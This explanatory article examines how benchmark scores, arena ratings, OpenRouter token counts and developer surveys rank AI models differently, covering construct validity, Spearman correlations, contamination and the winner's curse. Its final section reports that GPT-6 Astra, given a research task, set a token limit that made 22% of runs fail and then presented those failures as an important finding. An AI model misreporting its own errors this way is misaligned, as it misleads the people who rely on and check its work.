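# Benchmark rankings and real usage as evidence about AI models

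## What do benchmarks, arenas, usage figures and developer reports each claim to show?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code or carry out longer tasks on request. People compare LLMs using four main kinds of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many models to compare their scores. An arena is a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt (the text a user sends) and vote for one. Usage figures measure how much people use each model. Developer reports are what programmers who work with the models say about them in surveys and elsewhere.

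These sources often rank the same models differently, partly because each kind of number comes from a different activity.

### The act behind each number

Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, has its own small benchmark. On September 2, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) posted results for Claude Fable 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic had released the day before. The model solved 58 of 63 runs on 21 tasks, or 92%. That tied it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though the full set of runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5. Each data point is a graded answer. The benchmark's designers choose the tasks and the rule for passing, so a score requires no users and could appear within a day of the release. A composite index merges a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number.

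The best-known arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The site describes itself as a tournament in which two unnamed models answer side by side and the visitor votes for the better response. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. One price comparison on Arena, from late August 2026 or after, lists Claude Fable 5 at a rating of 1506 and a price of $40 per million tokens, and GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 1475 and $0.21. By the usual chess formula, a 31-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes between the two, excluding ties. Voters do not know which model wrote which answer, so they can't take the price difference into account.

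Usage figures most often count tokens, the units of text, often parts of words, in which AI companies measure and bill a model's input and output. A usage share is a model's part of all recorded use, whether measured in tokens, requests, users or money. Much of the public data comes from OpenRouter, a router, which is a service that passes requests to many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter ranks models by the tokens they process, counting both prompts and answers. In one week of late October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, led with 35.4 trillion tokens. The free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash came fourth with 12.6 trillion. Usage figures like these therefore reflect both paid and free requests.

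*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used records of billions of requests. Each record held the time, the model, the token counts and details such as whether the request was cancelled, but the researchers had no access to the text of any prompt or answer. A correct answer and a nonsensical one of the same length look the same in these records, and a user who asks again because the first answer was bad adds to the model's total.

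Developer reports show what developers say about AI tools. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked in its *Developer Survey 2026* how far people trust the output of AI tools at work. Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", the most common reply. Under 7% chose the reply that included trusting it for important work decisions.

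| Source | Recorded act | Who chooses the task | Who judges the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A graded answer | The benchmark's authors | A scoring rule |
| Arena | A vote between two answers | The voter | The voter, on the spot |
| Usage figures | A paid or free request | The user, or software the user runs | Nobody on record |
| Developer reports | A statement | The developer, in the course of work | The developer, from memory |

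### Preferences, samples and constructs

Economists distinguish stated preference, which a person reports in a vote, rating or survey, from revealed preference, which an observer infers from the person's choices, given the options and prices they faced. Arena votes and surveys record stated preferences, while usage logs provide evidence of revealed ones. The two can differ among the same people. Stack Overflow's survey summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), puts Anthropic and OpenAI about level in use, with Google well behind, yet somewhat more respondents wanted to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. The example is weak because respondents also reported their own use, but it does show that using a model and wanting to keep using it are separate facts.

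The definition needs to mention options and prices because a developer may pick a model that costs a hundredth as much as another while thinking it the worse of the two, and the log will show only the pick. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their data observational and describing activity on the platform as shaped by the models on offer and their prices as well as by what users like.

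A second difficulty is selection bias, which arises when the people, tasks or results counted differ systematically from the ones of interest. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, so the results may not represent developers worldwide. OpenRouter's tables cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter, minus requests that users or apps keep private, so they omit usage that people pay OpenAI or Anthropic for directly. Arena voters are people who like trying out models. Benchmarks can also have selection bias, because someone chooses their tasks.

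Even a perfect sample would not settle what a benchmark score measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the benchmark's target. Its example is GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The target is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. A model might get the right answer without doing anything people would call reasoning, or reason well and lose the point over formatting. The paper reviews 445 benchmarks and finds that 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered evidence of construct validity.

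The word "construct" comes from the social sciences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a construct such as mathematical ability, which can't be measured directly, with height, which can be measured with a tape. Researchers can instead check whether several indirect measures of a construct are consistent with each other. If MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks, both measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate to some degree (convergent validity). Those scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for an unrelated skill (discriminant validity).

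This check also applies beyond benchmarks. If graded answers, votes, requests and statements all measured a single quality, how good the model is, the four rankings should roughly agree. Where they disagree, either some of the measures carry a lot of error or they measure different things. Error is a reason to correct or discount a ranking, but rankings that measure different things shouldn't be expected to match.

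### How usage became a rival ranking

For its first two years, Chatbot Arena had little competition as a measure of what people liked. That changed in April 2025, when researchers led by a team at the AI company Cohere accused it of favoring large AI companies, chiefly by letting them test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. The Decoder reported the accusation, which the arena's operators rejected. The same article described doubts from Andrej Karpathy, an engineer formerly at Tesla and OpenAI. He had found one of Google's Gemini models disappointing to use even though it ranked first by a wide margin, while Claude 3.5, which he considered among the strongest models for everyday work, ranked much lower.

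Karpathy then proposed OpenRouter's ranking as another place to look, in a post that Willison (2025) quoted at length in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Karpathy argued that people and companies on OpenRouter can switch models quickly, have private tests, and have an incentive to choose well. They also bring real work, where an arena visitor may bring a toy problem or a puzzle. When they pick one model over another, they are therefore voting, in his words, for "some combo of capability+cost". He suggested that a ranking built from such choices could become very difficult to game.

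That month's OpenRouter ranking supports the idea less than it appears to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th in the arena but first on OpenRouter, with 1.21 trillion tokens in a month, and Willison, a programmer, used it every day. But Karpathy and Willison both write software, and OpenRouter sells access to models to people who build software, so the ranking may have matched their experience because it sampled people like them. Free versions of two DeepSeek models also ranked fifth and ninth on OpenRouter, and users who pay nothing have less reason to choose carefully.

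Karpathy had reservations too, because he thought OpenRouter's usage was not yet large or diverse enough. Willison added that one very high-volume customer could shift the whole ranking by changing models, and hoped OpenRouter would find a statistical way to dampen the effect.

OpenRouter usage data is no longer in short supply. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the platform's total at 210 trillion tokens for the week ended November 22, 2026, about twice what the 2025 study used for its whole analysis. But a larger total doesn't show that usage is more diverse, because the growth could come from many new kinds of user or from a few heavy users running more software. Willison's worry therefore still applies.

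Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had been at the center of the arena dispute, took a similar view in a remark that Willison (2025) posted on May 1. He called many such benchmarks easy to game, said that Meta's team had found it fairly easy to tune a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for the top of the arena, and planned to "index primarily on the products". By late 2026 the press was regularly covering OpenRouter's token counts as a ranking. The Yicai story, for example, reported that Chinese models had led for a thirtieth week in a row.

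OpenRouter warns in its notes that the rankings do not measure users or spending, that some models use more tokens than others for the same work, and that a high token total does not make a model the best one for a task. It refers readers to a separate section of benchmark scores for accuracy and reasoning.

### Usefulness and good behavior

Karpathy's phrase refers to capability and cost. Capability is what a model can do under favorable conditions, and people often treat it as a sign of other qualities that need separate evidence.

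One of these is reliability, meaning how consistently a model does a task correctly, including on repeated and unusual cases. On the Rails benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 showed it was capable of solving 20 of the 21 tasks by solving each at least once. If each task got three attempts, as the totals suggest, the model passed 58 of the 60 runs on those 20 tasks, so it failed twice on tasks it could solve. Two failures in 60 may be fine for a programmer who runs the code before using it, but quite bad in a system that acts without anyone checking.

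Honesty is less closely related to capability. A model is honest to the extent that it avoids asserting what it represents as false and conveys its uncertainty accurately. A weak model that indicates when it can't answer a question is more honest than a strong model that argues persuasively for a claim it represents as false. Sycophancy is the opposite tendency, to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

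Alignment, which includes honesty, is the broadest of these terms and the hardest to define. It is roughly the fit between how a model behaves, including when nobody is checking, and what the people it serves and affects would want from it. Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks are often meant to measure qualities whose definitions people dispute, such as harmlessness, so interpreting an alignment score requires looking closely at what the test contained.

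Which model is most useful, and to whom, is therefore a separate question from which model behaves well. Evidence about who chooses which model, and at what price, bears directly on usefulness, and the answer should differ between a firm that sorts a million emails a day and a mathematician stuck on a proof. Usage could also be evidence of good behavior, but only to the extent that users notice bad behavior and leave because of it. The developers who trust output when they can easily verify it are well placed to notice code that does not run, but much less likely to notice a confident false statement that nobody checks.

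## How far do the rankings disagree?

In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on Chatbot Arena but first on OpenRouter by tokens processed. Willison noted that it rarely entered the arena's top ten, so its low rank there was typical. The model also had a clear lead on OpenRouter, where it processed about 16% more tokens than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came second.

Further down, the OpenRouter order depended on the site's practice of listing different versions of a model separately. DeepSeek V3 0324 came fifth in its free version and 11th in its paid one, but the two together processed 641 billion tokens, enough for third place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a second entry, in tenth place, for a version that reasons at length before answering. Combining its two entries would only have increased its lead.

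### The position in late 2026

By late 2026, different models led on OpenRouter. By Yicai Global's figures, the platform processed 210 trillion tokens in the week of November 16 to 22, about 29 times the weekly total a year earlier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed about 65 trillion of them, or 31%.

The order changes when OpenRouter ranks models by spending instead of tokens. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) reports shares of spending on software implementation, meaning writing code. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 22%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 10.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 6.4%. The DeepSeek model that led by tokens came sixth, with 5.2%.

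DeepSeek's 31% and 5.2% shares can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The 31% is its share of all tokens on OpenRouter, for every purpose. The 5.2% is its share of the money spent on implementation, which made up 16.2% of the platform's spending. DeepSeek's implementation revenue was therefore about 0.8% of all spending on OpenRouter. The model also earned money from other tasks, but these figures don't show how much. Still, the model with the most tokens wasn't the one on which people spent the most for implementation, partly because its tokens are cheap.

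An older and rougher estimate allows a fairer comparison because its rankings all cover the same apps and the same month. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?*, from around April 2026, covers one month of use by 30 apps that send requests through OpenRouter, and a different model leads on each measure. Claude Opus 4.6 led in spending, with about $25 million of an estimated $75 million. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro processed the most tokens, 5.49 trillion out of 35.56 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus appeared in the most apps, 27 of the 30. The dollar figures are approximate because CodeSOTA calculated them from listed prices.

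Usage rankings also change when requests are counted instead of tokens. Google received 13.6% of text requests in the week beginning November 2, the third-largest share of any developer, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*. Yet no Google model was in the top ten by tokens in the week to mid-November.

### Eight models on four lists

The table below compares eight models. The composite index is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and combines nine benchmarks of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The index scores come from a late-November copy of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, and the places are based on each model's best setting, with each model counted once. The text ratings are Arena's (2026) for November 22, except Kimi's, which comes from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on Arena's rankings.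 The token counts are OpenRouter's for a week ending in mid-November. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Model | Index, late Nov. 2026 (score) | Text arena, Nov. 22, 2026 (rating) | OpenRouter tokens, week to mid-Nov. 2026 | OpenRouter spending on implementation, Nov. 16–22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1st (65) | 8th (1502) | Below 10th (0.75 trillion) | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4th (60) | 1st (1527) | Below 10th (0.5 trillion) | 3rd (6.4%) |
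| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (59) | 5th (1507) | 6th (6.98 trillion) | 1st (22%) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12th (46) | 29th (1482) | 9th (3.92 trillion) | 2nd (10.1%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 19th (33) | – | 1st (58 trillion) | 6th (5.2%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28th (28) | – | 5th (7.68 trillion) | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 29th (28) | Below 30th (1476) | 4th (11.9 trillion) | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30th (27) | Below 30th (1448) | 8th (4.04 trillion) | – |

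Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model that ranks high in every column. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon score very well and have low token counts, but both were new to OpenRouter that week. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, so its count may cover less than seven full days.

Positions on these lists can change within a few weeks. On October 27, Opus 5.5 ranked first on the index with a score of 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By early November, Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it with 59, according to an earlier copy of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. By the end of November, Opus 5.5 had fallen to fifth, although its score had risen by a point. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, however, its rank by tokens rose from sixth in mid-November to fourth in early December.

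Some of the disagreement is noise. Fable 5.2's arena rating has a margin of error of 9 points either way, and the ratings of all the models from fifth to 14th place lie inside that range, so its eighth place is very uncertain. But its range doesn't overlap with that of Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a margin of 10 points, so noise doesn't explain why the index and the arena put those two models in opposite orders.

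The index's results can also change from one version to the next. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 45 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, and 32 on version 5, which came out in late October with a different mix of tests. The change affected some models much more than others. The best open-weights model (one whose developer lets anyone download it, or in this case had promised to) went from 3 points behind the leader to 12.

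A model's score also depends on how long its settings let it reason. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the highest setting and 35 on the lowest, which costs about a tenth as much per task. OpenRouter's customers choose their own settings, so some of the use in the token column came from a weaker configuration than the one in the index column.

### Measuring the agreement

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, expresses how well two rankings agree as a single number. To calculate it, number the models from 1 to n in each ranking. For each model, take the difference d between its two numbers and square it. Then add up the squares and apply the formula:

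ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation uses each model's position among the models in the comparison, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12th on the full index, counts as fourth. GPT-6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash have the same rounded index score and are ranked in the order Artificial Analysis lists them.

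The first comparison is between the index and tokens for all eight models. The second is between the index and the text arena for the six models that have figures on both.

| Model | Index rank of 8 | Token rank of 8 | d² | Index rank of 6 | Arena rank of 6 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 7 | 36 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2 | 8 | 36 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
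| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 5 | 1 | 16 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 3 | 9 | – | – | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 2 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 136 | | | 6 |

For the index and tokens, ρ = 1 − (6 × 136) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 816/504, or about −0.62. For the index and the arena, ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83. The same method gives about −0.54 for the arena and tokens, again with six models. Tests and votes appear to largely agree on how models rank, and both appear to tend toward the opposite order from usage.

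Eight models are too few to support a conclusion that strong. At the usual 5% significance level, a correlation across eight models has to be stronger than about 0.74 in either direction, and one across six models has to be stronger than about 0.89. None of these results reaches its threshold. The result for tokens also depends heavily on the two models that were new that week. Without them, the correlation weakens from −0.62 to −0.14, which is close to no relationship.

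The table's selection of models is a bigger problem than its small size. Each model is there because it scores well or because people use it heavily, and the hundreds that do neither are missing. Leaving them out can create a negative correlation where none exists in the full market, because among the models that remain, the ones with low scores must have high use. If the table also had eight models that all scored lower and were used less than the present ones, with no correlation between score and use among themselves, the correlation between the index and tokens would be about +0.68. So −0.62 describes these eight models and is very weak evidence of whether better models generally get more use.

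The same effect helps explain why published correlations between tests and arena ratings tend to be high. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied an automatic test in which one language model judges the answers of others. Correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers raised the test's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. In *MixEval*, Ni and colleagues (2024) selected questions from existing benchmarks that resembled what people ask online, and reported a correlation of 0.96. Both teams were trying to reproduce the arena's order, and both compared models that ranged from weak to strong. Almost any reasonable test can separate a very weak model from a very strong one, so a high correlation across the whole range doesn't show someone choosing among the ten best models whether the sources agree about those ten.

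### Disagreement within coding

The rankings may disagree partly because they cover different kinds of work. The text arena covers everyday chat, while software accounts for 40.2% of the money spent on OpenRouter. Looking only at coding removes part of that difference.

Claude Opus 5.5 does well on most of the coding lists. Besides leading in spending on implementation, it led FrontierCode 2.0 in late October with 46%. This benchmark has 132 tasks from open-source projects, and the grade depends on whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. Opus 5.5 was second in Arena's ranking for front-end development (the parts of a website or app that users see) in the week to November 22. It was 5 points behind Fable 5.2, which is within the margin of error.

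OpenAI's models also look more consistent. Souissi (2026) observed in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that they did better in standard tests than in people's votes in the first week of November. This was still true of general chat later that month. No OpenAI model was in the top 15 of the text arena on November 22, although GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the index later in November. But in front-end development, OpenAI had four of the top ten places, so much of the gap between its test scores and its votes seems to be specific to chat.

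The rankings still disagree about Google's models. In Arena's (2026) text ranking for software and IT prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon took the first two places on November 22, and Opus 5.5 was ninth. On FrontierCode, Argon scored 25.7% (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*), far below Opus 5.5. But only 22 rating points separate first place from 15th in the Arena software ranking. By the chess formula, the first model would win about 53% of its votes against the 15th. Voters hardly distinguish between these models on software prompts, so their order in the ranking carries little information.

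The front-end ratings are much more spread out. Opus 5.5 is 161 points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which is 23rd. Under the formula, that gap means Opus 5.5 should get about 72% of the votes between them. Yet DeepSeek is less of an outlier in coding than the token count suggests. Its 28% on FrontierCode was the highest score of any model whose weights were already available, and slightly above the scores of Argon, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Luna. DeepSeek also ranks sixth in implementation spending, which is much closer to its test results than its first place in tokens.

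Kimi K3.1 Pro's rankings are the hardest to reconcile. It was second in implementation spending but 17th in front-end votes. It scored only 25.5% on FrontierCode but 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the other coding benchmark in the index, where it led the models Artificial Analysis tested. Customers who spent heavily on Kimi may have been doing work more like Terminal-Bench's tasks, or they may have liked its price. The public figures can't distinguish between these explanations because OpenRouter's "implementation" category covers many kinds of coding.

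## What does a benchmark score measure, and what distorts it?

Kimi K3.1 Pro's very different results on two coding benchmarks suggest that a score depends on both the model and how the testers choose, run and grade the tasks. The easiest way to see the effect of those choices is to follow a single score from start to finish.

### From tasks to a score

GDP.pdf tests whether models can work with long professional documents. Surge AI created it, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which it describes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The sample is 100 tasks from ten professional fields, covering 4,592 pages of documents. The prompt contains the task and the full text of the documents. Models that accept images also get pictures of the pages, so a text-only model may miss what a chart shows. Models cannot use tools, such as code execution. Each model attempts every task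 five times, and another language model grades the answers against a list of criteria.

An answer passes only if it meets every criterion on its list. The lists average about 13 criteria, so a model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would pass about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). With partial credit, the same answers would score about 95%.

The final score is the share of the 500 attempts that pass. Counting a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed would give a higher score, and requiring all five to pass would give a lower one. A GDP.pdf score is therefore a model's average success on one sample of tasks, with one set of inputs and tools, according to one grader and one passing rule.

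### Two ways to merge scores

GDP.pdf makes up 5% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table shows all nine components of version 5.0.1, as of November 24, 2026.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Tasks × attempts | How answers are graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | 91 × 1 | AI judges, using checklists and side-by-side comparisons |
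| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 5% | 657 × 1 | Program checks the end result |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 × 5 | AI judge |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (open-source projects) | 15% | 132 × 3 | Automatic tests and an AI judge |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 66 × 3 | Automatic tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (command-line tasks) | 15% | 70 × 3 | Automatic tests |
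| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 × 5 | Program checks the answer |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | AI judge compares the answer with the correct one |

Each category counts for a quarter of the total. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. The average of these scores is 26.05, and the model's official total is 26.0. Someone who sees only the total can't tell that the model scored about three times as high in knowledge work as in science.

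Artificial Analysis chooses different weights for different readers. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for individual professions. The finance and accounting index gives AA-Briefcase a weight of 30%, twice its weight in the main index.

The research organization Epoch AI merges scores differently in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026. A model doesn't need results on all of them. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. A model gets a higher ECI if it does well on harder benchmarks.

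For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve that links a model's ECI to its expected score. Such a curve can be written as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, the expected score would be 73% for a model with an ECI of 160, 95% for one at 180 and 98% for one at 190.

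Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks affects the order of models on the ECI, even though the index isn't divided into fixed quarters. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Adding more software benchmarks could therefore change which model comes first overall.

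### Leaked questions and training for the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or answers. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Developers can search their data for exact copies, but Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that such searches miss paraphrases, partial solutions and online discussions of the questions.

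Song and colleagues looked for signs of such leaks using 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. In the control condition, one copy of a model passed each question on as fully as it could to a second copy, which answered without seeing the original. In the other conditions, one or more copies deleted part of the question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant material before passing it on. The damaged questions often produced better answers than the intact ones, which shouldn't happen consistently. The extent of this varied between models. They suggest that the combined fragments triggered memories of the benchmark.

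That is only one possible explanation. Using several copies gives the answering model several versions of the question, and a copy may work out part of the solution while rewording it. With only 100 questions, a gain of a few points could also be luck. The experiment is a reason to check whether two equal scores deserve equal trust, but it can't show how much of either score came from leaked material.

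Keeping questions private is a more direct defense. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA on 657 tasks that are not public. This makes it much harder for the tasks to get into training data, but it doesn't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching high school students to the SAT. The model may improve at that kind of task without improving at other work, in which case a high score overstates the broader ability people take it to measure.

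### Saturation and the choice of tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. A much better model could gain at most two points on the first and none on the second. On the invented ECI curve above, raising the ECI from 150 to 160 adds 23 points to the expected score, but raising it from 180 to 190 adds only 3.

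Testers can replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, members of its benchmarking team argue that saturation is less alarming than it seems and discuss how AI can speed up the creation of new benchmarks. But new tests can change the score gaps between models, as version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index did. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on an earlier version of the index, but the two tied at 53 on a later one.

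The choice of tasks can also make models look more useful than they are. Benchmarks are easier to build from tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that runs correctly. Those tasks also suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. As a result, benchmarks tend to overrepresent the kinds of work that developers can most easily train models to do. Benchmarks and training both underrepresent work whose success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

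Even people who want realistic tasks disagree about which ones to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They expect the strongest models to matter most in a few fields, so they criticize benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. This suits someone tracking the most advanced models, but a town council choosing an AI assistant would learn more from some of the excluded tasks.

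### The software around the model

To carry out long tasks, a model needs software, often called a harness or scaffold, that sends it instructions, runs its commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's default harness and 99.9% with a harness from OpenAI. Willison explains that OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories, so the model could build on what it had already done. The test also cost less with OpenAI's harness, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

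The score on the default harness makes it easier to compare models under the same conditions, while the score on OpenAI's harness gives a better idea of what Astra can do with software made for it. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the default harness would be misleading.

The long reasoning behind a top score also takes time and money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, and generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model. Someone who wants an answer in ten seconds can't expect the performance the score measures.

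### The winner's curse

Even a benchmark with no leaks and a sensible choice of tasks will, on average, overstate the ability of the model that comes first. Its tasks are a sample, so each model's score depends partly on how well the sample suits it. The model with the highest score tends to be lucky as well as good. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

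Suppose ten models would each solve 75% of all possible tasks of some kind, and a benchmark contains 100 of those tasks. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the ten will average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 82%, although the model that gets it is no better than the other nine. With 400 tasks, the highest score would average about 78%.

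Real models tend to succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so they share some of their luck and the effect is smaller. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated the size of this effect on public benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (November 2026), where "SOTA" means state of the art. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They used results from early 2026 for 173 entries, each usually a model combined with a particular harness.

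Their method imitates the luck of choosing tasks:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank the entries on those tasks.
2. Take the winner's score on the 268 tasks and subtract the same entry's score on all 500.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a smaller sample has more noise.

The number 268 is 500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks helps because some gaps in the original scores are due to luck. A smaller sample adds more noise relative to those gaps, so the method is less likely to count them as real differences in ability.

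The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point drop. The order at the top was also uncertain. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the redrawn rankings, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a top tier whose members the benchmark couldn't reliably separate.

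They applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a part of LiveBench with only 50 tasks. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the top tier had more than one entry.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations where they knew each model's true ability, it reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The correction only accounts for luck in the choice of tasks. It can't remove the effects of contamination or selective reporting, and it doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs of the same test.

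The same kind of luck may help explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's surprising first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so Kimi's score of 67% could have a standard error of almost 6 points from the choice of tasks alone. Repeating each task three times reduces the luck in individual attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks.

### Do high scores mean useful work?

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that this doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes if an employee had submitted it.

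Some of the mistakes were hard to spot from the finished work. While running a small experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered chart. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment.

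A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported similar results. None of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee.

Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If it removes every task that models master, no model will appear to meet the standard on the tasks that remain. The tasks also come from one research organization, so the results may not apply to an accounting firm or a hospital.

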